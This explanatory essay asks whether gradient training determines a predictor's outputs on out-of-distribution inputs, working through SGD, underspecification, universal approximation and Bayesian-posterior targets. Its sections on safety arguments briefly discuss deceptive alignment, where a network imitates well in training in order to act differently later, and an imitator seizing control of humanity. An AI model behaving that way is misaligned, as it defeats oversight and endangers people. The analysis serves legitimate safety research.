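# Can gradient training make a predictor match any target on inputs unlike its training data?

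## What does it mean to match a target on inputs unlike the training data?

A machine-learning system that sorts photographs or continues a sentence is a mathematical function that takes an input and returns an output. To build one, a developer collects examples, picks a family of functions with adjustable numbers, and runs a procedure, nearly always some version of gradient descent, that adjusts the numbers until the function gives the right outputs on the examples. Training corrects the function only on these examples, but people then use it on inputs unlike any of them, such as a street after snowfall or an animal missing from the photo collection. Extending a fitted curve past the last data point raises the same difficulty. Training partly determines the outputs on such inputs, but how much, and could a better training procedure determine them completely?

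A *predictor* is a trained function that takes an input x and returns a label, a number or a probability distribution. The *target* is the function the developer wants the predictor to match. It has a value on every input, including those that never appear in training. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, treats the target as an unknown function and the predictor as a member of a family indexed by θ, the list of adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. A *loss* scores one output against the right answer, with lower scores for better outputs. When the outputs are numbers, a common loss is half the squared difference between the two.

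The *training distribution* gives each input x a probability p(x) of being the next training example. An input is *novel*, or out-of-distribution, if p(x) is zero or negligible.

### One step of gradient descent

A simple example is the predictor f(x) = wx + b, whose two parameters both start at zero. The target is 2x. The first training example is x = 2, where the target is 4. The predictor returns 0, so the error is −4 and the loss is 8.

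The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. The slope for w is the error times the input, −8, and the slope for b is the error, −4. Both slopes are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small number, the *learning rate*, and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a learning rate of 0.1, w becomes 0.8 and b becomes 0.4. The output at x = 2 is then 2.0, halfway to the right answer, and the loss has dropped from 8 to 2. Training repeats these steps with another example.

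A neural network has millions or billions of parameters instead of two, and a computer calculates the slopes by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers (*backpropagation*). The step is otherwise the same. *Stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD, is the version that picks its examples at random, one at a time or in small batches.

### What the average leaves out

Standard gradient training tries to make the average loss small. Write ℓ(θ; x) for the loss at input x when the parameters are θ. The average over the training distribution, and its gradient, are

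L(θ) = Σₓ p(x) ℓ(θ; x)

∇L(θ) = Σₓ p(x) ∇ℓ(θ; x)

For a finite list of inputs, the second line follows from the first because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum, and Weissmann gives conditions under which the gradient can still move inside it (roughly, the loss must be smooth and have finite averages). The same result implies that the gradient SGD computes from one randomly drawn example is a noisy estimate of ∇L that is correct on average.

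If p(x) = 0 for some input, that input's term in L is zero, however badly the predictor does there. Changing the target at that input therefore changes neither L nor ∇L for any setting of the parameters. So if two training runs share a starting point and a sequence of random draws, and their targets differ only on inputs of zero probability, they will take the same steps and end with the same predictor.

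A rare input still affects the average loss, but only slightly. If p(x) is one in a million, a loss of 10 at x adds 0.00001 to the average, and a run that draws a million examples has about a 37% chance of never drawing x. Because p(x) multiplies the gradient at x, a very large gradient can partly make up for the input's rarity. Also, once the predictor fits the common inputs, their gradients shrink toward zero, and the rare input's term may be most of what remains. How error grows as examples become scarcer therefore has to be measured.

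It would be a mistake to conclude that the output at an unsampled input stays where it started. In the example above, the single step on x = 2 also moved the output at x = 10, from 0 to 8.4, because the same w and b serve every input. The size of that move is the learning rate (0.1), times the shortfall at the trained example (4), times a similarity between the two inputs, which for this predictor is 2 × 10 + 1 = 21. Ren (2025), in the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, builds an account of neural networks on this kind of spill-over from one example to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing unwarranted refusals by language models, restates the underlying formula, which comes from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. After one step on the example (x, y), the change in the predictor's log-probabilities at another input x′ is

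−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y), plus terms of order η²

where η is the learning rate and G is the error signal at the trained example. K compares how the outputs at x′ and at x respond to changes in the parameters, and A adjusts for the fact that probabilities must sum to one. Nothing in the formula requires x′ to have positive probability. What the formula lacks is any term for the target at x′.

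So the output at a novel input depends on the starting parameters and the spill-over from other inputs, but not on the right answer at that input. Sometimes the spill-over helps. If training continues on inputs between 0 and 5, the small predictor settles on w = 2 and b = 0 and returns 20 at x = 10, which is correct for the target 2x. If the target were instead 2x up to 5 and zero beyond, training would be identical and the predictor would still return 20 at x = 10, where the correct output would be 0.

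In practice SGD usually draws from a fixed list of examples sampled from the distribution p, so any photograph outside the list has zero weight in the sum, even an ordinary cat photograph from the same source. That photograph is *unseen* but not novel, and statistical learning theory applies to such inputs. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) gives a standard bound on the gap between average loss on the stored examples and average loss over p. The gap narrows with more examples and can widen with a richer family of functions. But the average over p excludes inputs to which p gives no weight, so the predictor's error on them can be arbitrarily large without affecting the bound.

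### Representing, distinguishing and reaching a target

"Can the network match the target?" runs together three matters that have different answers.

A predictor can *represent* a target if some setting of its parameters produces that target. A straight line cannot rise to x = 5 and then drop to zero, so the two-parameter predictor cannot represent that target, whatever the training data. Large networks rarely have this limitation, since universal approximation theorems show that big enough networks can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded region.

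*Distinguishing* concerns whether the target has a lower loss than its rivals. On training inputs between 0 and 5, the line 2x and the function that drops to zero after 5 both have zero loss, so minimising the loss gives no reason to prefer either.

*Reaching* the target depends on the training procedure. Even if the target is representable and has the lowest loss, gradient descent may stop somewhere else. Bottou and colleagues describe training deep networks as a nonconvex problem (one where a downhill path may end short of the lowest point) that is intractable to solve to global optimality, and practitioners settle for approximate solutions. A *strong optimiser*, an idealised procedure that always finds the lowest value of the loss it is given, would solve this problem, but it would not make the target representable or give it the lowest loss.

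Textbooks make similar divisions but draw the lines differently. Weissmann separates approximation, training and generalisation. *Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015) follows Bottou and Bousquet in splitting a predictor's excess loss into approximation error, estimation error (the error from having finitely many samples) and optimisation error. All of these are errors in average loss under p. Infinite data would remove estimation error, but it would not distinguish two targets that differ only at inputs where p is zero, because it would include no examples of those inputs.

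Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make this argument about language models, and their main experiment separates the three matters. They trained a small Transformer (the network type behind current language models) on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a ever follows a b. They then gave the network opening strings that already broke the ordering rule, like "abaa". No training string begins that way, so the training loss doesn't depend on how the network continues them. The question is whether the network still finishes the string so that the counts match.

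The network trained only on a^n b^n strings completed rule-breaking openings with matching counts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs, while an untrained network never did. The experimenters also trained two comparison versions with an added loss term on rule-breaking openings. The version trained on completions with matching counts reached 83%, and the version trained on mismatched counts scored 0%. All three had nearly the same validation loss on the original kind of string, between about 0.020 and 0.022. The same architecture can therefore represent very different behaviour on these openings, and the ordinary loss does not separate the versions. The 43.7% figure results from the *implicit bias* of the training procedure, its tendency to pick some functions over others that fit the data equally well. The comparison versions show what the original loss permits, but because they saw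 rule-breaking openings in training, they are not evidence that training on a^n b^n strings alone would ever arrive at 0% or 83%.

Reizinger and colleagues extend the point to inputs that are possible but very rare. In a simplified statistical model of text, they start with a distribution whose most probable answer is correct when a prompt contains enough worked examples of a task. They then change the distribution only on prompts of that form, so that its most probable answer is wrong. Long prompts of this form are so improbable that the change can increase the loss by less than any chosen amount. So even when a target is the unique best fit, other distributions can score almost as well and give quite different outputs on rare inputs.

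### Kinds of unlikeness

Inputs can differ from the training data in several ways, which raise different problems for both the target and the predictor.

An input unlike the training data can be **a shifted version of a known input**. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. This is usually called *covariate shift*, which the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels given the input stays the same. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian in the dark, so the right answer is known and the only doubt is whether the predictor returns it.

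**An input can combine known parts in an unseen way.** The string "abaa", for example, puts familiar letters in an unfamiliar arrangement. The right answer for this string is debatable, because matching the counts is one reasonable way to continue, but the training strings don't establish it as the only correct one.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane. Neither label is correct, so asking whether the predictor matches the target makes sense only after someone adds a third output or decides that the right response is to give each label equal probability.

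A class can be rare in the training data without its inputs being novel as a group. Suppose one training scan in ten thousand shows a particular tumour. The class has positive probability, so labelling its scans correctly lowers the expected loss, but only slightly because they are so rare. If the tumour later becomes common among the patients, this is a *label shift*, in which the shares of the classes change while the inputs within each class look as they did before.

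The literature does not use these names consistently. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for the appearance of classes absent from training, whereas *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses it for a changed relationship between input and target. If the labels change while the inputs stay the same, the developer has a different target, and no input need be novel. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, complain that the ambiguity lets researchers mistake progress in limited cases for general progress. They also criticise the common definition on which any difference between training and test distributions makes the test data out-of-distribution. Doubling the share of dogs in a test set would make it out-of-distribution under that definition, even if every photograph in it were ordinary. Defining novelty for each input,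 through p(x), avoids this problem.

### Novelty comes in degrees and depends on the description

Inputs can differ from the training data by degrees. A street scene that darkens from noon to midnight, for example, doesn't become novel at any particular minute. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compares this to the sorites paradox, the puzzle about how many grains make a heap, and replaces the yes-or-no label with a grid. It takes images from a large collection, ImageNet-21K, and measures how far each lies from its nearest neighbour in the smaller ImageNet-1K, once by content and once by other features. Each scale has eight levels, which gives 64 grades of unlikeness, though both the number of levels and the measure of distance could have been chosen differently.

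*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) likewise treats content and conditions as independent axes. A bicycle may be new to a system that knows everything else in the scene, and the same system may do badly at night even when it knows every object. An image could be extreme on one axis and ordinary on the other, so there is no single answer to how novel it is, even for a fixed training set.

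Whether an input counts as unlike the training data can depend on how finely we describe it. Almost every new photograph is unique as an exact grid of pixels, but one described only as "a picture of a cat" is one of thousands. Similarly, the string "abaa" contains only letters that occur in the training strings, but its adjacent pair "ba" occurs in none of them.

Probability density, the continuous counterpart of p(x), does not solve the problem, because it depends on how the inputs are recorded. Suppose the training inputs are lengths spread evenly between 1 and 100 centimetres, so that every length in the range has the same density. If we record the logarithm of each length instead, a 99-centimetre object has 99 times the density of a 1-centimetre one, though the objects are the same. A 200-centimetre object has zero density either way, so this kind of change can alter how rare an input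 appears but not whether it is absent altogether. Zhang and Wischik also note, in *Falsehoods That ML Researchers Believe About OOD Detection*, that the intuitive method of classing low-density points as novel has failed in deep learning settings.

For a particular network's output, the relevant description of the inputs is the one built into K in the formula above. Training on one photograph may change the output a lot for a photograph that looks unrelated to a person, and only a little for one that looks similar.

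## Would a strong enough optimiser fit any target everywhere?

When a developer uses a powerful optimiser to train a predictor towards a target, it is natural to infer from the optimiser's power that the predictor should match the target. The *overgeneralisation objection* is that this reasoning, if sound, would show that training can fit any target on any input. Someone might accept that conclusion as a description of what a strong optimiser could do, or find it absurd and reject the reasoning for that reason.

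### The objection in numbered premises

As a claim about strong optimisers, the argument goes like this:

1. The loss is lowest when the predictor matches the target.
2. A strong optimiser always finds the lowest loss.
3. A large enough network can represent any target, or come as close to it as anyone likes.
4. So a strong optimiser with a large enough network will match any target on every input.

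A predictor that matches the target everywhere has the lowest training loss, but so does every predictor that matches it only on the training inputs. Knowing that an optimiser is strong enough to reach the lowest loss therefore doesn't tell us which of these predictors it will return.

As a *reductio*, an argument that refutes a view by drawing an impossible conclusion from it, the objection runs differently:

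1. Suppose that a predictor must match its target on novel inputs simply because the optimiser was strong.
2. This reasoning uses no fact about the particular target. It therefore applies equally to a rival target that has the same values on every training input and different values on some novel inputs.
3. Both targets supply the optimiser with the same training data, so with the same starting point and random draws it returns the same predictor.
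4. One predictor cannot match both targets where they differ.
5. So the strength of the optimiser does not guarantee a match on novel inputs.

The reductio works, but only against arguments that rest on the optimiser's strength alone. If an argument has the further premise that the target is, say, the simplest rule that fits the data, the rival may not have that property, in which case step 2 fails.

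Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* uses both kinds of argument. It argues that an advanced AI system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction, because seizing control of humanity and letting it die out would be a very poor imitation of anyone. In such a system, it says, "powerful forces of optimization are seeking a target that is fundamentally existentially safe". The reductio refutes that sentence taken alone. A rival target could match human behaviour in every training situation and differ in situations that never arise in training, and training would optimise for that target too.

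Cohen and Hutter try to rebut the argument that an imitator might learn to act optimally, instead of humanly, in certain contexts. They reply that a model of the data that is human in most contexts and optimal in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome". This is a premise about simplicity, so its force depends on the implicit bias of the training procedure.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss *deceptive alignment*, the worry that a system might imitate well during training in order to act differently later. They argue that the scheming part of such a network would do nothing useful in training except approve the imitation, so gradient descent would lower the loss by putting those parameters to better use. Here the strength of the optimiser does matter, because a stronger one should remove unwanted behaviour on inputs unlike the training data if that behaviour uses parameters the network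 needs for accuracy on the training data. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Cohen and Hutter say their argument is not conclusive.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that a model about which we know only that it trained on a prediction task "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution". "Could" here means that we don't know what the model would do, not that its outputs on novel inputs are random. The paper then proposes that such a model might infer hidden states of the world and predict observations from them, and draws some conclusions from this about how the model would generalise.

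### What universal approximation leaves unproved

Premise 3, the one about capacity, has good support. Tang (2022), in *Machine Learning Lecture 17*, states a common version of the universal approximation theorem. The inputs are lists of d numbers between −1 and 1. The target f must be *Lipschitz*, which means that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Then for any tolerance ε > 0 there is a network g with

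|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the region.

The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. "Every x" includes points far from any training example, but only those inside the region.

The network may have to be enormous. The number of nodes in Tang's statement grows like 2^d. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784, and 2^784 is about 10^236. Targets that a computer can calculate quickly need far fewer nodes because, as Tang notes, a network with on the order of T² nodes can carry out any computation of T steps.

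Polynomials and decision trees are also universal approximators, but we can infer little from that about their predictions on novel inputs. Both can approximate 2x as closely as we like on inputs from 0 to 10. Suppose we fit them to 2x only on inputs from 0 to 5. At x = 10, a straight line, which is a polynomial, returns the correct value of 20. A decision tree returns a constant on each range of inputs, so at x = 10 it returns the value it learned for the top range, which is about 10.

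Premise 2, that training always finds the lowest loss, is an idealisation. Tang reports that training even a network with two layers and three nodes is NP-complete. This means that nobody knows a fast method that works on every dataset, and such a method would also solve a large class of hard problems quickly. The proof turns instances of a hard problem into data points, so it concerns the worst case, and ordinary training sets may be much easier.

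### Networks can fit random labels

Experiments suggest that true labels are easier to fit than random ones. Tang's lecture reproduces a figure from the best-known experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues (2017) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". Standard image networks trained on these labels with unchanged settings still reached zero training error. Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images of pure noise.

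On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels with no tuning. One exception was AlexNet, an older design, which failed to converge on random labels when the experimenters added weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

The experimenters also showed by construction that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can give any labels to n inputs of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 parameters are enough, which is a small network by current standards.

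This is stronger evidence than universal approximation, because gradient descent actually found the parameters. But it covers only the training images. On test images, the networks trained on random labels had an error of about 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Those test images came from the same source as the training images, so ample capacity and zero training error were not enough for accurate predictions even on new inputs similar to the training data.

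The same kinds of network do well on test images when trained on the true labels. When the experimenters randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fit the training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So success on unseen images depended on regularities in the labels, and the optimiser cannot create those regularities if the target has none.

### Which targets can gradient flow reach?

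In *Learnability of high-dimensional targets by two-parameter models and gradient flow*, Yarotsky (2024) studies mathematically which targets training can reach. Yarotsky points out that proofs of universal approximation show that good parameters exist but don't guarantee that gradient descent will find them.

In this setting, a target consists of m output numbers for each of N training inputs, so it is a point in a space of d = N × m dimensions. A model is a smooth function that maps W parameters to a point in the same space. *Gradient flow* is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A target is learnable if gradient flow from a fixed starting point brings the loss to zero.

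If W is at least d, it is easy to design a model that learns every target. Its outputs can be a suitable linear function of the parameters, which makes the loss convex with a minimum of zero. If W is smaller than d, gradient flow misses some targets whatever the model, and there are missed targets arbitrarily close to any given target. Under a mild condition on the model, there is also a ball of targets for which gradient flow gets stuck near its starting point.

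One of the proofs is easy to picture with a single parameter. If gradient flow is run towards each target in a closed loop for the same length of time, the resulting parameter value varies continuously around the loop. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology then implies that some pair of opposite targets has the same parameter value. The model therefore gives the same output for both targets, and that output must differ from at least one of them by at least half the distance between them. This holds at every moment, so gradient flow cannot converge on all the targets in the loop.

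Yarotsky's main result is that, for any probability distribution over targets in a finite-dimensional space and any small ε, there is a model with only two parameters for which gradient flow learns every target except a set with probability below ε. The construction uses infinitely many ever smaller boxes of targets nested inside one another, and Yarotsky proves that most models written with elementary functions cannot do the same. The model is impractical, but it shows that a small parameter count alone does not prevent training from reaching nearly all of a chosen collection of targets.

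For CIFAR-10 with ten outputs per image, d is 500,000, and many networks have more parameters than that, so the impossibility results don't apply to them. His guarantees of success hold only for specially designed models (a linear one when W is at least d, and the nested two-parameter construction when W is smaller), so they don't cover these networks either. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) likewise separates what networks can express from what training can learn, for functions of strings of bits. It finds that networks trained with SGD can be more powerful than those trained with plain gradient descent, and it proves limits on SGD when each step may change only some of the weights or when the gradients are noisy enough.

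Yarotsky's paper measures the distance between two targets as an average over the distribution of inputs, which is its most important detail for the overgeneralisation objection. Targets that differ only on inputs to which the distribution gives no weight count as the same target, so "learns every target" means matching every target only on the inputs that have weight.

### Same data, same network

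Step 3 of the reductio holds for every training procedure, not only for gradient descent. Write training as a procedure A that turns the data D and the random seed s (which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples) into a predictor:

f = A(D, s)

The target enters this formula only through its values in D, so two targets that agree on every training input yield the same f.

It makes no difference how sophisticated A is. It may try many architectures, tune its settings on held-out examples or search every possible function, as long as D includes every example it uses. Even an exhaustive search finds a vast number of functions tied at the lowest loss, and something other than the loss has to break the tie.

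Lerner made this argument in an online forum with two examples. In one, the trained network matches the underlying function, but only by coincidence. In the other, the underlying function is a sinusoid that produces the same training data, so training gives the same network, which predicts a flat line. This can happen with sin(πx), for instance, if all the samples are at whole numbers. Every sampled value is then zero, as it would be for a target that is zero everywhere.

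Suppose the target is arbitrary, in the sense that its label at each novel input is drawn uniformly at random from k possible labels, independently of the training data. Any label the network predicts then has a 1/k chance of being correct, so the expected accuracy on novel inputs is 1/k for every network and every training procedure.

With 100 novel inputs and 10 possible labels for each, 10^100 targets fit the training data equally well. The trained network gives each input one label, so it matches at most one of those targets exactly. Against a randomly chosen target, it gets 10 labels right on average, and it gets more than 20 right for fewer than one target in a thousand. Training with another random seed might produce different labels, but the average would be the same.

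Real targets are rarely like this. The labels of street scenes at night are closely related to the labels of street scenes by day, so a predictor can score far above 1/k by learning that relationship, or far below 1/k by learning the wrong one. The calculation therefore doesn't predict the accuracy of any particular system, but it does show that even a strong optimiser can't fit every target everywhere, because whatever makes a predictor more accurate on some targets must make it less accurate on others.

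### What if every input appears in training?

One way to avoid the same-data argument is to imagine training data that includes every possible input. Commenters on the forum post *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* disagreed about whether this would be enough. The post contrasts perfect optimisers, which check every possibility, with imperfect ones like gradient descent. The commenters wanted a definition of *outer alignment* (roughly, whether a training objective is a good one) that set aside problems of generalisation.

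One side proposed assuming infinite data, meaning that every possible input appears in training. The second side objected that the best predictor might still depend on the mix of examples, such as whether 25% or 98% of them came from the training environment and the rest from the environment of use. The first side answered that this was a problem for reinforcement learning but not for supervised learning, where perfect loss requires the right answer on every input, however rare. The second side replied that this holds only if identical inputs always have identical labels.

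A strong enough optimiser would match the target on every input if losses are never negative, each input has a single correct label and positive probability p(x), the network can represent the target, and the optimiser reaches an average loss of exactly zero. This is because the average loss Σₓ p(x) ℓ(θ; x) can be zero only if the loss is zero at every input with positive p(x), however small p(x) is.

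The critic's example was a medical scan that doesn't contain enough information to settle whether the patient has cancer. With enough data, the same scan would appear many times, sometimes from patients with cancer and sometimes from patients without it. Suppose 30% of patients with this scan have cancer in the training environment and 60% do in the environment of use, and the scan is equally common in both. If 98% of the examples come from the training environment, the overall cancer rate is 30.6% and the best single label is "no cancer". If only 25% do, the rate is 52.5% and the best single label is "cancer". The best predictor therefore depends on how much of the data comes from each environment, even though every input appears in both training sets.

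The critic added that a real network does something similar with inputs that are alike but not identical. If it cannot distinguish two scans, it must give them the same output, and the more common scan has more influence on that output.

How exactly training minimises the loss also matters, because a rare input barely affects the average. If training stops at an average loss of 0.001, the loss at an input that makes up one example in a million can still be as high as 1,000. Similarly, a predictor that fails at random on an average of one in every 10N inputs has about a 90% chance of getting through N training examples without failing.

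The proposer's claim is true of a strong optimiser under idealised conditions, but the critic is right about training in practice. Even an optimiser that comes very close to the minimum loss may leave the predictor's outputs on rare inputs almost unconstrained.

### What if the training data determine the target?

A more ambitious solution is to choose a target that the data determine on every input. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a system called Scientist AI. The system's predictor, Q, takes a question y and context x, both written as statements, and returns the probability that y is true.

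The target is a Bayesian posterior. The *prior* P₀ assigns probabilities to possible causal models of the world and, in the paper's example, favours those with shorter descriptions. Conditioning P₀ on the dataset Dₙ gives the posterior Pₙ, which raises the probability of models that explain the data well. The posterior has a value for every question in the system's language, including questions about unobserved events.

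In the earlier example, one target was 2x everywhere and the other was 2x up to x = 5 and zero beyond. Suppose the prior gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Both fit training data between 0 and 5 equally well, so the posterior probabilities are also 0.9 and 0.1. At x = 10, the predictor's target is then a distribution that gives 20 a probability of 0.9 and 0 a probability of 0.1, whichever function is true.

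The same-data argument doesn't apply to such a target. Two worlds that produce the same data also have the same posterior, given the same prior, so a predictor can match the target in both. But matching it may not make the predictor any more accurate about the world. For the 100 novel inputs, a prior that treats every labelling as equally likely gives a posterior of 0.1 for each label on each input. The best guesses of a predictor that matched this target perfectly would still be right only a tenth of the time.

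The posterior's predictions on novel inputs therefore depend heavily on the prior. Bengio and colleagues also require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event, so that what the system learns about the past carries over. The designers choose the prior and this requirement openly, whereas ordinary training leaves such choices to implicit bias. Their choices may still be wrong. The paper's safety guarantees are relative to Pₙ, not to the true state of the world, and Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to recognise hazards.

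### Does generalisation become optimisation?

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J(Q) that reaches its minimum, zero, if and only if Q(y | x) equals the posterior Pₙ(y | x) for every query in a fixed family of bounded length. They write that such an objective turns the usual problem of generalising from training to deployment into a question of optimisation. More computation brings Q closer to Pₙ without more data.

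This is correct for a strong optimiser, and it fixes premise 1 of the original claim because only one function now has the lowest loss. Two difficulties remain in practice.

The posterior may have a value on every query even if no one can calculate it, and the paper describes it as intractable in general. Training would therefore have to use indirect signals, such as inconsistencies between the predictor's own answers. For instance, the probability of rain should equal the probability of rain with wind plus the probability of rain without wind, and a trainer can check this without knowing whether it rained. Consistency alone doesn't single out the posterior, because many sets of beliefs are consistent. The paper states the properties that J must have but leaves open how to approximate J efficiently.

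The other difficulty is that training can visit only a sample of the queries. In the paper's safety argument, J is an average over a *training-query distribution* π:

J(Q) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼π [ J₍ₓ,ᵧ₎(Q) ]

where J₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ is the loss on one query. This has the same form as the average loss in ordinary training, with π in the place of p. If the loss on each query depends only on the answer to that query, π must give every query some weight, or else J could be zero while Q was wrong somewhere. And if π spreads its weight over a huge family, most queries get almost none. There are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Even if only a minute fraction are sensible questions, no training run will sample more than a sliver of them.

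Bengio and colleagues require π to give safety-relevant queries a combined weight of at least a fixed amount τₛ. Training therefore samples such queries regularly, but no single query has a guaranteed minimum weight. Answers to queries that training never samples come from spill-over, as they do in any network.

The design helps here because a developer can freely generate questions, including ones about situations with no labelled examples. Many inputs that would have been unlike the training data then become new samples from the training distribution, π. Statistical learning theory applies to the average error over π. The remaining gap is between π and the questions people ask once the system is in use.

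The convergence claims bridge this gap by assumption. Write λₙ for the distribution of queries in deployment, Qₜ for the predictor after t steps of training. The paper assumes that there are error margins δₜ, shrinking to zero, for which

λₙ{ (x, y) : |Qₜ(y | x) − Pₙ(y | x)| > δₜ } → 0.

In words, the assumption is that the share of deployment queries on which the predictor is off by more than a shrinking margin δₜ goes to zero. The authors use this to prove that unwarranted confidence becomes rare. For a tolerance ρ = 0.1, a failure is a query on which Q gives more than 95% and the posterior less than 90%, or Q gives less than 5% and the posterior more than 10%. Every failure involves a gap of more than 0.05, so once δₜ falls below 0.05, the assumption implies that the share of failures goes to zero. The proof is sound, but all the difficulty is in justifying the assumption, because a unique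 minimum only distinguishes the target from its rivals. It remains to be shown that training reaches that minimum.

The paper acknowledges that its result is distributional, so after any finite amount of training the predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries. It compares this to scientific theories that held up well until an experiment probed a new regime. The comparison is apt, since such an experiment is a good example of a novel input.

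### A bound on dangerous predictors

Because the predictor may not match the posterior everywhere, Bengio and colleagues also try to bound the chance that its errors are dangerous. The designers specify a harmful event H. A *guardrail* withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimates, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount (log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an event happens to the probability that it doesn't). A predictor is dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, deploying it would raise the log-odds of H under the posterior Pₙ above a safety threshold, compared with never answering.

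The argument sorts predictors into *loss bands*, groups with nearly the same value of J. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's parameters are at their random starting values. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof multiplies the two quantities within each band and averages the results over the bands. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in each band and training increases that fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a thousand. If training could increase the fraction a millionfold, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability.

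The argument therefore depends on both numbers being small. For R_shell, the authors argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a mental-health chatbot's guardrail, which would have to misjudge 100 critical turns in conversations with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20000. For C_bad, the authors forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after people use the system's answers. They argue that training then has no tendency to favour dangerous predictors.

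The authors give the figure of 10^−20000 only as an illustration. It assumes that errors are independent, which their theorem does not. That assumption suits neural networks poorly, because the same parameters produce every answer. If one mistaken idea about vulnerable users caused all 10,000 errors, the fraction of predictors making them could be close to one in a hundred. The authors acknowledge in the appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the relevant errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes.

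There is also some reason to doubt that patterns of behaviour stay rare when training gives them no direct signal. After training, Reizinger and colleagues' small Transformer often matched the counts on rule-breaking openings, which it had never seen, while an untrained one never did. This comparison doesn't measure C_bad, which compares predictors with the same loss, because an untrained network has a much higher loss than a trained one. The pattern was also harmless, but the result does show that training on one set of inputs can produce a coordinated pattern on another.

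The overgeneralisation objection doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem doesn't rely on the strength of the optimiser. It holds at every stage of training and doesn't claim that the predictor matches its target on every query. Its weakness is that nobody can yet calculate either number. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but they acknowledge that finding none wouldn't prove it.

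## Which of the functions that fit the data does gradient descent choose?

When different functions fit the training data equally well, the starting parameters, the design of the network or the path that gradient descent takes may determine which one training produces. In a small enough model, we can work out the answer by hand.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a predictor returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for the input (x₁, x₂), and its only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 2. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is proportional to that weight's input, so the slope for w₂ is 0 at every step. Gradient descent therefore moves w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ where it started.

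At the new input (0, 1), the trained predictor returns w₂, which training leaves unchanged. If w₂ started at 0.3, the output is 0.3, whether the target is 5 or −40.

A training input usually involves several weights at once. Suppose the only example is (2, 1), with label 5. Any weights for which 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit it perfectly, including (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 1). Each step of gradient descent changes w₁ twice as much as w₂, so a run that starts from (0, 0) ends at (2, 1), the perfect fit closest to the starting point. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the same fact in a larger model, where gradient descent from zero reaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

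Other optimisers reach different functions. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which here cancels the factor of two, so both weights rise together and end at about 1.67. At (0, 1), the predictor trained by gradient descent returns 1 and the one trained by Adam returns about 1.67, although the data, loss and starting point were the same. Weight decay would also change the result in the first example, by shrinking w₂ towards 0 even though no training example involves it.

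### Kernel regression when the test inputs shift

Kernel regression extends this calculation to curved functions. A *kernel* K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. Training minimises the squared error on P examples plus a penalty, with strength λ, on functions that are complex by the kernel's own measure. The solution is

f(x) = Σ_μ α_μ K(x, x_μ), with α = (**K** + λI)⁻¹ y

where x_μ is the μ-th training input, y is the list of labels, **K** is the table of similarities between training inputs and I is the identity matrix. The prediction at a new input is thus a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. The two-weight model, started from zero, is the case where K(x, x′) = x₁x′₁ + x₂x′₂. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have similarity 0, so the prediction at (0, 1) is 0.

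Neural networks also have a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that determines how much training on one input changes the network's output on another. In the infinite-width limit, this kernel stays fixed during training, and kernel regression describes the trained network.

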